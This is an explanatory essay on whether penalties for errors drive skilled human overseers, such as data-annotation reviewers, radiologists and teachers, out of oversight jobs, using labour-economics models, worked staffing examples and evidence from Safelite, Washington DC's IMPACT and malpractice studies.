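# Do penalties for mistakes drive away the best human overseers?

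## The argument and its four premises

An overseer is someone whose job is to judge the work or conduct of other people, or of a machine, and to catch what is wrong with it. Examples include auditors, journal referees, content moderators, company directors, and a senior radiologist who rechecks brain scans already read by software. Institutions that depend on overseers often punish their mistakes. A sanction is any loss imposed on an overseer for an error or for neglect, such as damages, lost pay, dismissal, suspension, public blame, or rejection of the overseer's own work. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), for instance, proposes that machine-learning conferences deduct points from referees whose reviews their peers judge unacceptably poor. The usual defence of sanctions is that they make people careful, but according to an argument from labour economics, they also change who is willing to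 do the job and may drive off the best people first.

Claru's *Annotation Audit Specialist*, a job advertisement for people who check how other workers have labelled data, offers hourly pay plus a bonus that depends on the reviewer's own accuracy. A third reviewer audits that accuracy on a random sample. A harsher version of the job might pay a flat $800 a week, with the employer taking back $20 for every fault that the audit shows the reviewer let through. A careful, practised reviewer expects the audit to find about three such misses a week however hard she tries, which would leave her $740. A publisher would pay her $760 to copy-edit, so she turns the job down. A less skilled applicant expects eight misses, which would leave him $640. His best alternative pays $600, so he accepts.

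Both reviewers would have accepted the job without the penalty. The stronger one declines because of it, even though it costs the weaker one more than twice as much as it would have cost the stronger one. The penalty need not be monetary, since a public record of misses could have the same effect on someone whose livelihood depends on their reputation.

What decides the matter is each person's outside option, meaning the value to that person of the best thing they could do instead of this job. For the practised reviewer it is the $760 of copy-editing. Put generally, the argument has four premises:

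1. Skilled overseers have better outside options than unskilled ones.
2. The sanction does not fall so much more heavily on the unskilled that it offsets this advantage.
3. People respond to the sanction by leaving the job or declining it, and not only by taking more care.
4. The skill that oversight loses in this way outweighs the care that it gains.

If all four premises hold, a penalty worsens the oversight it was meant to improve. Each later section tests one or more of these premises, using the same numbering.

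### Who can afford to leave

Premise 1 derives from an older theory about wages. *Efficiency Wage Models of Unemployment* (Yellen, 1984) surveys theories of why firms pay more than they seem to need to. In one of them, abler people hold out for higher pay, so a firm that pays more draws abler applicants. A sanction is in effect a pay cut of uncertain size, so by the same reasoning it should drive able people away. Yellen notes that the theory is convincing as an explanation of unemployment only where firms can neither measure effort and pay by results nor dismiss those who produce too little. Oversight often comes close to meeting this condition, since nobody may know what an overseer missed until the fault does damage.

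The economist Albert Hirschman suggested a related idea about customers. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts his example of a poor public school, where the parents who care most about quality may pull their children out. He suggested that the school then loses more from no longer hearing their complaints than it gains from the shock of their leaving.

Premise 1 seems plausible for overseers of AI systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that domain experts typically fill the role, and they can usually return to work in their own field. The EU's AI Act also favours skilled overseers. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, the Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff, though for many such systems the duties now start only in December 2027. But skilled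 people can lack good outside options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes an expert AI-training workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and people with new advanced degrees entering a very difficult job market. Some skills, such as spotting mislabelled images, may also be worth nothing to other employers.

Premise 2 is about the penalty itself. Unskilled overseers make more mistakes, so a sanction that tracked mistakes perfectly would penalize them more, perhaps enough to make them leave first whatever their alternatives. But real sanctions track mistakes imperfectly. Yellen points out that an employer who collects the fines has a reason to find fault, and *Want Better ML Reviews?* accepts that its penalties will sometimes hit the wrong referee. The more sanctions depend on luck, the closer skilled overseers' expected penalties come to everyone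 else's. If skilled overseers also get the hardest cases, they may be penalized more than everyone else and could then be the first to leave even with quite ordinary outside options, so premise 1 is not strictly necessary.

### Leaving the job and working harder at it

*Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026) separates two effects of a change in incentives, one on how much people produce and the other on who applies. For sanctions, the effort effect is the change in how carefully those who stay do the work. For example, the weaker reviewer, facing a $20 penalty for each miss, starts reading every item twice. The selection effect is the change in who takes, keeps or leaves the job, as when the practised reviewer goes to the publisher. Adverse selection is a selection effect that lowers the share of skilled people among those who do the job. It occurs, for example, when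 two practised reviewers leave a team of ten and novices replace them.

The two effects are hard to tell apart from outside. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) explains why for pay in general: when workers choose between contracts, any difference in their output mixes the ability they brought with the effect of the contract they chose. An employer who introduces fines and sees accuracy rise cannot tell from that alone whether the same people are trying harder or different people are now doing the job. Unchanged accuracy is also ambiguous, because greater care and lower skill may have cancelled out.

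They can also interfere with each other. IZA World of Labor's *Efficiency wages* notes that higher pay attracts more promising applicants and also makes staff keener to avoid anything that might get them dismissed. A fine that makes a job less worth having therefore also makes staff less afraid of losing it.

Premise 4 is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that skilled reviewers catch 90 per cent of faults and unskilled ones 70 per cent. A team with equal numbers of each, and equal workloads, catches 80 per cent. Now suppose that a sanction makes everybody more careful and raises both rates by three percentage points. The team then catches more faults than before only if skilled reviewers still make up more than 35 per cent of it. With a skilled share of 40 per cent, the team catches 81 per cent of faults, and with a share of 30 per cent, it catches 79 per cent.

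The three points are invented, and the real gain could be much larger where people had barely been checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people without a suitable incentive to verify an AI's recommendation accept it by default, even where their own judgement would have done better. In a workforce like that, a penalty could drive away many experts and still improve oversight.

### The rival view

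Economists more commonly expect the opposite. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis call it conventional wisdom that stronger incentives attract a disproportionate share of able workers, because able workers gain most from them. By the same reasoning, penalties should most deter error-prone workers, who expect the largest penalties.

Seabury (2009), in *Does Malpractice Liability Reform Attract High Risk Doctors?*, builds a model on this reasoning. Doctors in the model know how productive they are and hospitals do not. Avoiding risky care costs the less productive doctors more, so they run more risks, draw more claims, and gain more from moving to a state where the law limits what a claim can cost. A state that lightens its penalties should therefore collect the riskiest doctors, and a state that keeps them heavy should shed a few. (Seabury calls this movement adverse selection, as does Lieber (2013),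 in *Medical Malpractice Reform, the Supply of Physicians, and Adverse Selection*. It is the error-prone moving towards light penalties, which is the reverse of the worry about skilled overseers fleeing heavy ones.)

This is a serious view. It assumes that people know roughly how error-prone they are, but not that the unskilled have better alternatives. Seabury explicitly assumes that doctors know they differ in the malpractice costs they can expect. A poor reviewer who believes they are good has no reason to stay away. Seabury also allows that doctors may differ only in how likely they are to be accused, and notes that they would still sort themselves. But they would then sort by exposure to lawsuits, which may have little to do with skill.

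The two sides agree on the mechanism but disagree about the size of its effects. In the labelling example, the weaker reviewer expects to lose $100 a week more in penalties than the stronger one, but the stronger reviewer's outside option is worth $160 a week more, so she leaves and he stays. If her outside option were worth $700 a week and his $660, he would leave and she would stay under the same penalty. In a whole population, the result also depends on how many reviewers of each kind are close to leaving.

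### Which mistakes the sanction punishes

An honest error is a wrong judgement made with reasonable care, while neglect means not doing the job. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI contractors had lost their work for handing it to an AI. This was neglect, because humans were supposed to review the AI responses, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it* explains. A conscientious expert has little to fear from sanctions for neglect, since avoiding them requires only doing the job, not talent. The argument about skilled overseers therefore bears mainly on sanctions for honest error, and on sanctions whose enforcers cannot tell honest error from neglect.

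Aviation law tries to specify the difference. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety incidents, defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish front-line staff for decisions that fit their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations.

Courts have a harder time because, after an accident, people tend to reason backwards from the harm to a missing precaution, as the AI-governance lawyer Htin warns in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. One of Htin's examples is the safety driver of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been streaming a television show and was charged with negligent homicide. Htin attributes the lapse to the loss of attention that comes from passively watching a machine that nearly always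 works, although it looks like plain neglect. Anyone considering such a job has to reckon with the risk of blame, whether a lapse comes from neglect or from the work itself.

Honest errors also come in two sorts, missed faults and false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there seem to be enough to justify stepping in. A radiologist who steps in at the wrong moments leaves some patients undertreated and others overtreated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) makes the same division for workers who screen child-welfare calls with the help of a risk score. They make an error of omission when they dismiss a case wrongly scored as low-risk, and an error of commission when they take up a case wrongly scored as high-risk.

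Sanctions often follow only one of these mistakes. A patient whose radiologist missed a haemorrhage has an obvious grievance, but a patient who had a needless second scan may never learn that it was needless. Overseers notice this difference. Gaube and colleagues write that the negative consequences overseers expect from errors and interventions affect how they interpret the evidence. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) suggests that tennis officials are especially reluctant to repeat a wrong "out" call, which could provoke a dispute.

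Overseers who are penalized only for misses can avoid penalties by flagging everything, without quitting or taking more care. This weakens premise 3, since fewer people need to quit. But it helps premise 2, because an unskilled overseer can now keep a clean record too. Skilled overseers are better at telling faulty work from sound work, and a penalty for misses alone doesn't reward that skill. Flagging everything stops working when overseers are also blamed for flagging sound work. Htin describes social workers using predictive software who are blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

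### Fewer overseers, or worse ones

The number of reviewers who leave after a sanction is introduced does not show whether the skilled share has changed. Suppose there are 100 reviewers, 40 of them skilled, and 20 leave. If 8 of those who leave are skilled, the skilled share stays at 40 per cent. If 14 are skilled, the share falls to 32.5 per cent, which is adverse selection. If only 2 are skilled, it rises to 47.5 per cent, the result expected on the rival view.

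Losing 20 people can itself do harm, since those who remain have more cases and less time for each, but the employer can fix this shortage by hiring more people of the same quality. A fall in average skill is harder to see and harder to fix. Lieber writes that lighter liability will probably attract doctors to a state, but asks whether they will be the doctors the state wants, which a head count doesn't show. When Seabury reviewed the research on liability and the supply of doctors in 2009, most of it had counted doctors or their hours without comparing how high-risk and low-risk doctors responded.

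## When a penalty repels the skilled more than the unskilled

A penalty lowers the skilled share of a workforce when it drives off a larger percentage of the skilled than of the unskilled. This can happen even if most of those who leave are unskilled. If 50 of 100 skilled reviewers and 250 of 1,000 unskilled ones quit, the skilled share falls from 9 per cent to 6.

Castro-Pires and Georgiadis derive this condition from a model with high-skilled and low-skilled workers, who know their own type. Outside options vary among workers of the same type, but the skilled tend to have better ones. The employer posts a pay scheme, and workers apply if the job is worth at least as much to them as their outside option. Applicants then take a screening test, which the skilled pass more often, and the employer hires at random from those who pass.

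In this model, a new pay scheme changes the skilled share of hires only by changing the share of each type that is willing to apply. The number of unskilled people in the labour market and the accuracy of the test affect how high the skilled share is, but not whether a new scheme raises or lowers it. A scheme that attracts more applicants of both types improves selection only if the number of skilled applicants rises by a larger percentage than the number of unskilled ones. A penalty deters both types, so it improves selection only if the number of skilled applicants falls by the smaller percentage.

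### A staffing example

Suppose a firm pays each reviewer $1,000 to check 100 cases, then starts to deduct $10 for each error. Skilled reviewers err on 5 per cent of cases, so they expect to lose $50. Unskilled reviewers err on 15 per cent and expect to lose $150. Each group has 1,000 potential reviewers. Skilled reviewers' outside options are spread evenly from $900 to $1,100, and unskilled reviewers' from $400 to $1,100. The table shows how many of each type would take the job, first with no penalty and then in five variations.

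| | Job's value to skilled | Job's value to unskilled | Skilled willing | Unskilled willing | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $1,000 | $1,000 | 500 | 857 | 37% |
| $10 penalty | $950 | $850 | 250 | 643 | 28% |
| Penalty, pay up $50 | $1,000 | $900 | 500 | 714 | 41% |
| Penalty, pay up $100 | $1,050 | $950 | 750 | 786 | 49% |
| Penalty, skilled also err on 15% | $850 | $850 | 0 | 643 | 0% |
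| The same, pay up $50 | $900 | $900 | 0 | 714 | 0% |

The penalty costs the unskilled three times as much as it costs the skilled, yet it halves the number of skilled people willing to do the job and cuts the number of unskilled by only a quarter. The skilled people who would have taken the job at $1,000 all have alternatives worth at least $900, so a loss of $50 is enough to make half of them turn it down. Most of the unskilled have no alternative worth nearly that much.

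In the fifth row, the firm gives its skilled reviewers the hardest cases, and their error rate rises to 15 per cent. The job is now worth $850 to them, which is less than any of them could get elsewhere, so they all leave. A $50 raise doesn't bring them back, because it only lifts the job's value to $900, the least that any of them could get elsewhere.

When the skilled share falls from 37 to 28 per cent, the average error rate rises only from 11.3 to 12.2 per cent. The penalty would offset this increase if it made the remaining reviewers careful enough to avoid about 7 per cent of their errors. Premises 1 to 3 all hold in this example, but premise 4 could still easily fail.

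The two rows with higher pay and unchanged error rates show that the damage comes more from the loss of pay than from the link between pay and errors. After a $50 raise, the skilled are as well off as before the penalty and the unskilled are $100 worse off. The firm collects about $109 per reviewer in penalties, so each reviewer costs it about $941, down from the original $1,000. If it had cut everyone's pay to $941 with no penalty, the skilled share would have been about 21 per cent instead of 41.

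With a raise of $100, the firm returns nearly everything it collects, and the skilled share rises to 49 per cent. This agrees with a result in the paper: if workers don't mind risk, making pay depend more steeply on results always improves selection, provided that average pay stays the same before anyone changes how hard they work. If workers dislike risk, steeper pay may not improve selection, because it is also less predictable.

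### The condition for a small penalty

The same reasoning gives a formula for the effect of a penalty small enough to drive away only people who were almost indifferent to the job. Let *e* be a group's error rate, *G* the share of the group willing to take the job, and *g* the density of the group's outside options at the job's value, meaning the share of the group that leaves for each dollar the job's value falls.

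A small penalty lowers the job's value by the penalty times the number of cases times *e*. Multiplying that loss by *g* gives the share of the group that leaves, and dividing by *G* turns this into a percentage of those who were willing. The size of the penalty and the number of cases are the same for both groups, so they drop out of the comparison. The skilled share falls if

(*g*/*G*) × *e* for the skilled > (*g*/*G*) × *e* for the unskilled.

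The ratio *g*/*G*, which economists call the reverse hazard rate, measures how readily a group leaves. In the staffing example, each dollar taken off the job's value drives away 1 per cent of the skilled reviewers willing to do it, but only a sixth of 1 per cent of the unskilled. A penalty of $1 per error costs the skilled $5 and the unskilled $15, so it drives away 5 per cent of the skilled and 2.5 per cent of the unskilled. Because the skilled leave six times as readily, the penalty would leave the mix unchanged only if the unskilled made six times as many errors as the skilled, an error rate of 30 per cent.

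The formula seems to ignore the extra care that people take to avoid the penalty. This doesn't matter when the penalty is small, because for a reviewer who was already as careful as suited them, the burden of a little more care roughly cancels the benefit. When the penalty is large, the omission can matter a great deal. The reviewers who can avoid errors with the least burden then lose the least, and in the model extra effort is less of a burden for skilled reviewers.

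The condition also shows that premise 1 is too loose. Better outside options make skilled people quick to leave only if many of them are already close to leaving. Suppose that half of the skilled reviewers can earn $1,500 elsewhere and would never take the job, while the other half can earn between $400 and $750. As a group, they still have better options than the unskilled, and half of them still accept the job at $1,000. But the $10 penalty now drives none of them away, because even at $950 the job pays more than they could earn elsewhere. A quarter of the unskilled leave, as before, and the skilled share rises from 37 to 44 per cent.

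Castro-Pires and Georgiadis also suggest where outside options might come from. In their appendix, each worker receives several job offers and applies only if the employer beats them all, and skilled workers receive at least as many offers as unskilled ones. If the offers to both groups are equally good, then *g*/*G* is proportional to the number of offers, and one can compare the groups by multiplying offers by error rate. A skilled reviewer with four offers and a 5 per cent error rate scores 20. An unskilled one with a single offer and a 15 per cent error rate scores 15, so a small penalty lowers the skilled share. If the skilled reviewer had only two offers, the score would be 10 and the penalty would raise it. (In the appendix itself skilled workers also get better offers, which makes the comparison less simple.)

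Castro-Pires and Georgiadis prove that any small change that moves the payoffs of skilled and unskilled workers in the same direction would make selection worse under some outside options. For a penalty, the proof amounts to giving the skilled better alternatives until their readiness to leave outweighs any difference in error rates. The only changes certain to improve selection are those that make the job better for the skilled and worse for the unskilled. Adverse selection is therefore always possible, but the proof does not show that it is common.

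Field evidence on pay and selection is mixed. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Castro-Pires and Georgiadis cite studies in which higher financial rewards improved selection among civil servants in Mexico, made no difference among casual labourers in rural Malawi, and worsened it among health promoters in Uganda. All three studies concerned rewards, so their results don't automatically apply to penalties. The same version shows that steeper incentives that benefit everyone are sure to improve selection if *g*/*G* is at least as large for the skilled as for the unskilled. But a large *g*/*G* among the skilled also makes a penalty dangerous, because it means they respond readily to changes in pay and so are quick to leave over a fine.

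### The share of applicants who pass a test

An employer rarely knows what its staff could earn elsewhere, let alone the density of their outside options. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis therefore propose a method that requires neither. The employer gives applicants the same screening test before and after changing the pay scheme, and compares the pass rates. Skilled applicants pass more often, so a rise in the pass rate means the applicants have become more skilled on the whole, and a fall means they have become less skilled.

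In the staffing example, suppose that 80 per cent of skilled applicants and 40 per cent of unskilled ones pass the test. Before the penalty, 743 of 1,357 applicants pass, or 55 per cent. Afterwards, 457 of 893 pass, or 51 per cent. The employer can tell from this drop that selection has worsened, even without knowing the pass rate for each group. If it does know those rates, it can also calculate that the skilled share of those who pass has fallen from 54 to 44 per cent.

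Testing applicants helps separate selection effects from effort effects, because they take the test before the new scheme can change how they work. A company that hires people to check an AI system's output could test them on cases with known answers. But comparing pass rates from before and after the penalty was introduced only works if skilled and unskilled applicants are each as likely to pass as before. If the penalty prompts applicants to practise, or the company to make the test harder, the pass rate will change for reasons unrelated to selection. The test also covers only people who apply, so to learn whether a penalty drives off good existing staff, the company would need earlier scores for those who leave.

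One small trial can also help an employer predict the effects of other changes. The trial shows how the numbers of applicants and passes change. If the employer also knows how often each type passes, how each type performs on the job, and how much its workers value extra money, it can calculate how readily each type responds. Before imposing a penalty on everybody, it can use those two figures to estimate how a small penalty, or any other small change in the scheme, would affect the skilled share.

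### Safelite's piece rates

The best-known evidence that stronger incentives attract able people comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates that averaged about $20 a window. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent. According to the summary by Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, roughly half of the gain came from more productive installers joining the firm and the other half from existing installers working harder.

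An earlier version of the study, by Lazear (1996), separates the two effects. The total gain in that version was 36 per cent. When Lazear compared each installer's own output under the two schemes, the gain was 20 per cent, which is the effort effect. Much of the rest came from changes in who was doing the job. Turnover rose by about a fifth after the switch, but the most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the others.

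This is good evidence that able workers respond to what a job offers them, but it is little help in judging the effect of penalties. Safelite guaranteed its installers about $11 an hour, close to their old wage, however few windows they fitted, so fast workers gained without slow workers losing anything. Lazear shows that average ability must rise under such a scheme as long as some people stay on the guarantee and others earn more than it. Safelite had planned to cut the guaranteed wage by 30 per cent, which would have been closer to a penalty. Castro-Pires and Georgiadis report that it dropped the idea for fear of resignations and a union drive.

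Safelite did have sanctions for bad work, however. Under one rule Lazear describes, an installer whose windscreen broke had to replace it in their own time and pay for the glass. Under another, a randomly chosen colleague had to do the unpaid repair, and workmates pressed careless installers to improve or resign. Lazear doesn't separate the effect of these rules from that of the piece rates, so we can't tell from the study whether they drove anyone off. The rules also suited the work unusually well, since a badly fitted windscreen soon breaks and the company knows who fitted it, whereas a problem that an overseer misses may not come to light for years.

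Safelite was also only one employer among many. Rothstein (2013), in *Teacher Quality Policy When Supply Matters*, suggests that Safelite's scheme would probably have sorted workers less if the whole industry had adopted it. The same is presumably true of penalties. A labelling company that fines its reviewers may lose the best of them to a competitor that doesn't, but if every labelling company imposed the same fines, those reviewers would have to leave the trade to avoid them.

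### Dismissing weak teachers in Washington DC

IMPACT, which the public schools of Washington DC introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers, is a closer parallel to a sanction on overseers. It gave each teacher a yearly score from 100 to 400. For most teachers, the score was based mainly on classroom observations. Teachers who scored below 175 lost their jobs. Those who scored from 175 to 249 were rated "minimally effective" and were dismissed if they did not improve within a year.

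Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, found that 30 per cent of teachers with a first "minimally effective" rating chose to leave, compared with 13 per cent of those with higher ratings. Weak teachers might have left more often anyway, so Dee and Wyckoff also compared teachers just below the 250 mark with those just above it. The two groups had nearly the same scores, but only the lower one faced dismissal. About 20 per cent of those just above the mark left, and the threat of dismissal raised that share by about 11 percentage points for those just below. The effect was clear only in the second year, when the district first dismissed teachers for two low ratings in a row.

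The threatened teachers who stayed improved by 0.27 of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a teacher from the 10th to the 15th percentile. Dee and Wyckoff acknowledge that some of this improvement may be due to selection, because teachers who expected to do better next time had more reason to stay.

These results go against the argument about skilled overseers, and the selection condition helps explain why. When the penalty is dismissal, the error rate in the formula becomes the chance of losing the job. If a strong teacher is very unlikely to be dismissed, the product on the skilled side is close to zero, even if that teacher has excellent offers elsewhere. IMPACT also gave its best teachers bonuses of up to $25,000 and permanent raises of up to $27,000 a year. It therefore made the job better for strong teachers and worse for weak ones, which is the only kind of change that is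 certain to improve selection.

The comparison at the 250 mark shows how a threat affects teachers close to that line, but not whether the system as a whole put off excellent teachers or discouraged good people from applying. In WWC (2014), the US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse concluded that the 2013 paper did not meet the department's standards because it left out information needed to check that the groups were comparable at the start. The journal version, Dee and Wyckoff (2015), reports the same estimates.

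*Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) found that the threat of dismissal still led more low performers to leave after the district raised its standards in 2012. It also cites research showing that the teachers who replaced low performers were substantially better at raising pupils' achievement. If the system had scared off good applicants, the replacements would probably have been worse. But Dee and colleagues write that the system's effect on recruitment remains largely unknown, because the district introduced it everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group.

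### How far pay must rise when employers can dismiss people

Rothstein simulated teacher recruitment and departures together. In the simulation, people choose between teaching and other work with only a vague idea of how good they would be at teaching. Each year, those who teach receive a noisy measure of their performance, revise their estimate of their own ability, and get an outside job offer. Rothstein then adds a rule that dismisses teachers whose average score over their first two years falls below a threshold, set so that about 20 per cent of current entrants would fail.

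To keep the same number of teachers, schools then have to raise base pay by 12.6 per cent. The higher pay compensates new teachers for the risk of dismissal and attracts extra recruits. If schools have a fixed budget and fund the raise by making classes larger, the raise is 10.4 per cent. In the published version, Rothstein (2015) also concludes that stricter tenure decisions require substantial salary increases.

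With the higher pay, the rule sorts teachers well. The top quarter of teachers teach about 20 per cent more classes than before, and the bottom tenth teach 60 per cent fewer. Nearly all of this sorting happens after they start teaching. The weakest mostly lose their jobs under the rule, and many slightly better teachers quit after a poor first year, including some who would have passed. Strong teachers stay longer because the pay is better.

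The threat does little to sort people before they start, because they know little about their own ability. In the simulation, new teachers who are truly at the 90th percentile place themselves, on average, at only the 70th. Rothstein bases this partly on a survey in which experienced teachers forecast their chances of winning a performance bonus, and their forecasts were unrelated to who won. This is a problem for the rival view that penalties keep error-prone people away because they know they are error-prone. If overseers know their own ability no better than these teachers did, a penalty will discourage good and bad applicants about equally, and any useful sorting will happen only after they have some results to judge by.

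The simulation doesn't really test premise 1, because it assumes that outside offers are unrelated to teaching ability. Rothstein reports that allowing for a slight link among new entrants made little difference. The evidence on actual teachers is ambiguous. Rothstein cites research that found that better teachers earned more in their new jobs if they left, but were no more likely to leave. The link could be far stronger for radiologists or security experts, because other employers pay for much the same skill that they use in checking. The necessary raise might then be larger, and without it the best people might leave first.

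Even on Rothstein's assumptions, the benefits are modest. On a fixed budget, pupils' test scores rise by 0.018 of a standard deviation, and under more pessimistic assumptions the scores fall slightly. The best share of new teachers to dismiss is around 40 per cent in the main version and below 15 per cent in the pessimistic one. An earlier simulation by other researchers, which assumed that schools could always find equally good replacements at the same pay, put the best share at 80 per cent or more.

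All these figures also assume that the performance scores, though noisy, are right on average. In a 2012 version of the paper, Rothstein found that when measured and true performance diverge, the benefits of such policies nearly disappear while most of the costs remain.

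## Whether penalties fall on the people who make the mistakes

Premise 2 is about how much a sanction hurts skilled overseers compared with unskilled ones. In the staffing example, the firm counted every error correctly, and the unskilled lost three times as much as the skilled. Real sanctions depend on small samples, hindsight and which cases an overseer happens to get, and any of these can narrow the gap.

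Chance can narrow the gap in penalties between good and weak overseers, even when the auditor makes no mistakes. Suppose an overseer is right 97 per cent of the time. Every month her employer mixes 100 audit items (cases to which it already knows the right answer) into her work and sanctions her if she gets more than five wrong. She averages three errors a month on these items, but in about 8 per cent of months she will make six or more through bad luck, and over a year she has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one sanction. The table compares her with two weaker colleagues.

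| Accuracy | Chance of a sanction in a month | Chance of at least one in a year | Average number in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 8% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 38% | 99.7% | 4.6 |
| 92% | 82% | almost 100% | 9.8 |

If the sanction is a fine for each bad month, an overseer who is right 95 per cent of the time pays nearly five times as much as one who is right 97 per cent of the time. Under a fine for each error, the less accurate overseer would pay less than twice as much. But if one bad month means dismissal or a permanent mark on a public record, the less accurate overseer is almost certain to be sanctioned within a year, and the more accurate one has a 64 per cent chance of it. A fairly small difference in their outside options could then make the more accurate overseer leave first.

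The problem comes from repeatedly judging small samples. If the employer waited a year and sanctioned anyone with more than 60 errors in 1,200 audit items, the stronger overseer's risk would fall below one in 10,000. The colleague who is right 95 per cent of the time would still face a risk of just under 50 per cent.

A larger sample doesn't help distinguish the stronger overseer from the weaker one if her cases are harder. Suppose the employer gives her the hardest cases, and her accuracy on them is 95 per cent. Her risk of a sanction rises from 8 to 38 per cent a month, the same as that of the weaker colleague who does the easy cases. More auditing would only confirm that they have the same score.

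### Penalties for people who did the job properly

Auditors also make mistakes. The economist Gary Becker warned that a state setting penalties should consider how likely it is to punish the innocent. *Discouragement through incentives* (Vinogradov and Shadrina, 2018) presents a model based on that warning. In one example, a driver pays for parking, but the ticket slips out of the inspector's sight. A driver who foresees a fine for this may take the bus instead.

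In the model, an entrepreneur can keep an old technology that raises no question of compliance, or adopt a new one that is more profitable but has to meet environmental rules. The new technology is even more profitable if the firm breaks those rules. Inspectors sometimes fine a firm that has complied and sometimes miss one that hasn't. The fine must be large enough to make compliance worthwhile, but not so large that it scares compliant firms back to the old technology. If inspectors make enough mistakes, no fine can meet both conditions.

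The same reasoning applies to the practised reviewer who could earn $760 a week as a copy-editor. Suppose that reviewing is worth $800 a week to her if she works carefully and $900 if she skimps, because skimping saves effort. The weekly audit wrongly penalizes careful reviewers 25 per cent of the time and catches skimpers 70 per cent of the time. Skimping therefore raises the chance of a penalty by 45 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $222 to outweigh the $100 she gains by skimping. But at that penalty she would expect to lose about $56 a week to wrongful penalties even if she worked carefully. The job would then be worth about $744 to her, and she would leave to work as a copy-editor. She would stay if the penalty were below $160, but she would skimp.

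A novice whose best alternative pays $600 would stay under the higher penalty and do careful work. The audit is equally unfair to both of them, but only the one with the better alternative leaves.

In general, let *R* be the value of the job to someone who skimps, *r* its value to someone careful, and *F* the value of their outside option. No penalty can keep people both careful and in the job if

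(chance of penalizing the careful) / (chance of penalizing skimpers) > (*r* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

The left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.29 for the practised reviewer, while the right side is 0.67 for the novice. So an audit can be wrong quite often without driving anyone away, as long as it penalizes neglect much more often than careful work.

Vinogradov and Shadrina add two psychological effects. People who overestimate the chance of a wrongful penalty leave sooner, so an accurate inspector can still lose them if they don't believe the inspections are accurate. And someone who takes pride in good work, and would have been careful without any penalty, may stop being careful if the prospect of unjust punishment outweighs that pride. Both results come from a model rather than observation. Vinogradov and Shadrina acknowledge that wrongful penalties are less well documented than missed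 violations, and suggest this may be partly because people avoid activities where they expect to be wrongly penalized.

### How well malpractice claims track negligence

In most kinds of oversight, nobody knows how many errors there were, so nobody can say how many led to a penalty. But in medicine, researchers have reviewed patients' records and compared them with lawsuits. Most medical work isn't oversight, but diagnosis is close to it, since the doctor has to notice what is wrong and may be sued for missing it.

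The Harvard Medical Practice Study is the best-known attempt to measure whether penalties fall on the people who make the mistakes. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients hospitalized in New York in 1984 with statewide malpractice claims. Reviewers of the records had found that negligent care injured 280 of these patients, but only 8 of the 280 filed a claim. The researchers found 51 claims in all, most of them about events that did not meet the study's definition of a negligent injury. They concluded that malpractice litigation rarely identifies substandard care or holds providers accountable for it.

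Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compare malpractice lawsuits to a screening test for a rare disease, in which most positive results are false even if the test is good. Using the Harvard data and another large study, they calculate that negligently injured patients are on average more than 20 times as likely to file a claim as other patients. But only about 1 patient in 100 suffers such an injury, so at 20 times the rate of other patients, they would still bring only about 17 per cent of the claims.

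A ratio of 20 to 1 would easily satisfy the condition in Vinogradov and Shadrina's model for most people. But the ratio compares patients, and premise 2 is about doctors. Even a careless doctor treats most patients properly. Suppose that a careless doctor negligently injures 2 per cent of patients and a careful one 0.5 per cent. At 20 to 1, the careful doctor still faces 79 per cent as many claims as the careless one, because most claims against either doctor come from patients they didn't negligently injure. Mello and Hemenway similarly argue that, for the average hospital or group practice, even a substantial fall in negligent injuries would not reduce claims by much.

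There is more dispute about what happens after a patient sues. *Relation between negligent adverse events and the outcomes of medical-malpractice litigation* (1996) reports a ten-year follow-up of 51 cases. The patient won 10 of the 24 cases in which treatment caused no injury, 6 of the 13 in which it caused an injury without negligence, and 5 of the 9 involving negligence. The severity of the patient's disability seemed to predict an award, but negligence did not. If that is right, a doctor's exposure to awards depends heavily on how hard or risky that doctor's cases are.

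But these numbers are very small. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* (Baker, 2005) argues that a large body of research on closed claims contradicts the follow-up, and that the legal system seems to filter out most of the weaker claims. Baker also thinks the original Harvard data could equally well support the conclusion that most claims are reasonably related to injury and negligence. He accepts the finding that most people with a valid claim never sue.

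The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006). Trained physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers, using the insurers' files and the medical records, and judged that 37 per cent of the injuries did not result from error. Claimants received payment in 73 per cent of the claims that involved error and 28 per cent of those that involved an injury but no error. About four-fifths of the paid claims (653 of 811) involved an error. Payments also averaged less where there had been no error, at about $313,000 compared with $522,000.

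A doctor who loses money over a claim has usually made a mistake. But a lawsuit is unpleasant enough to be a penalty even for a doctor who wins. The claims took an average of three years to close after the insurer opened a file. Those that involved no error cost about as much to defend as those that did, and were more than twice as likely to go to trial.

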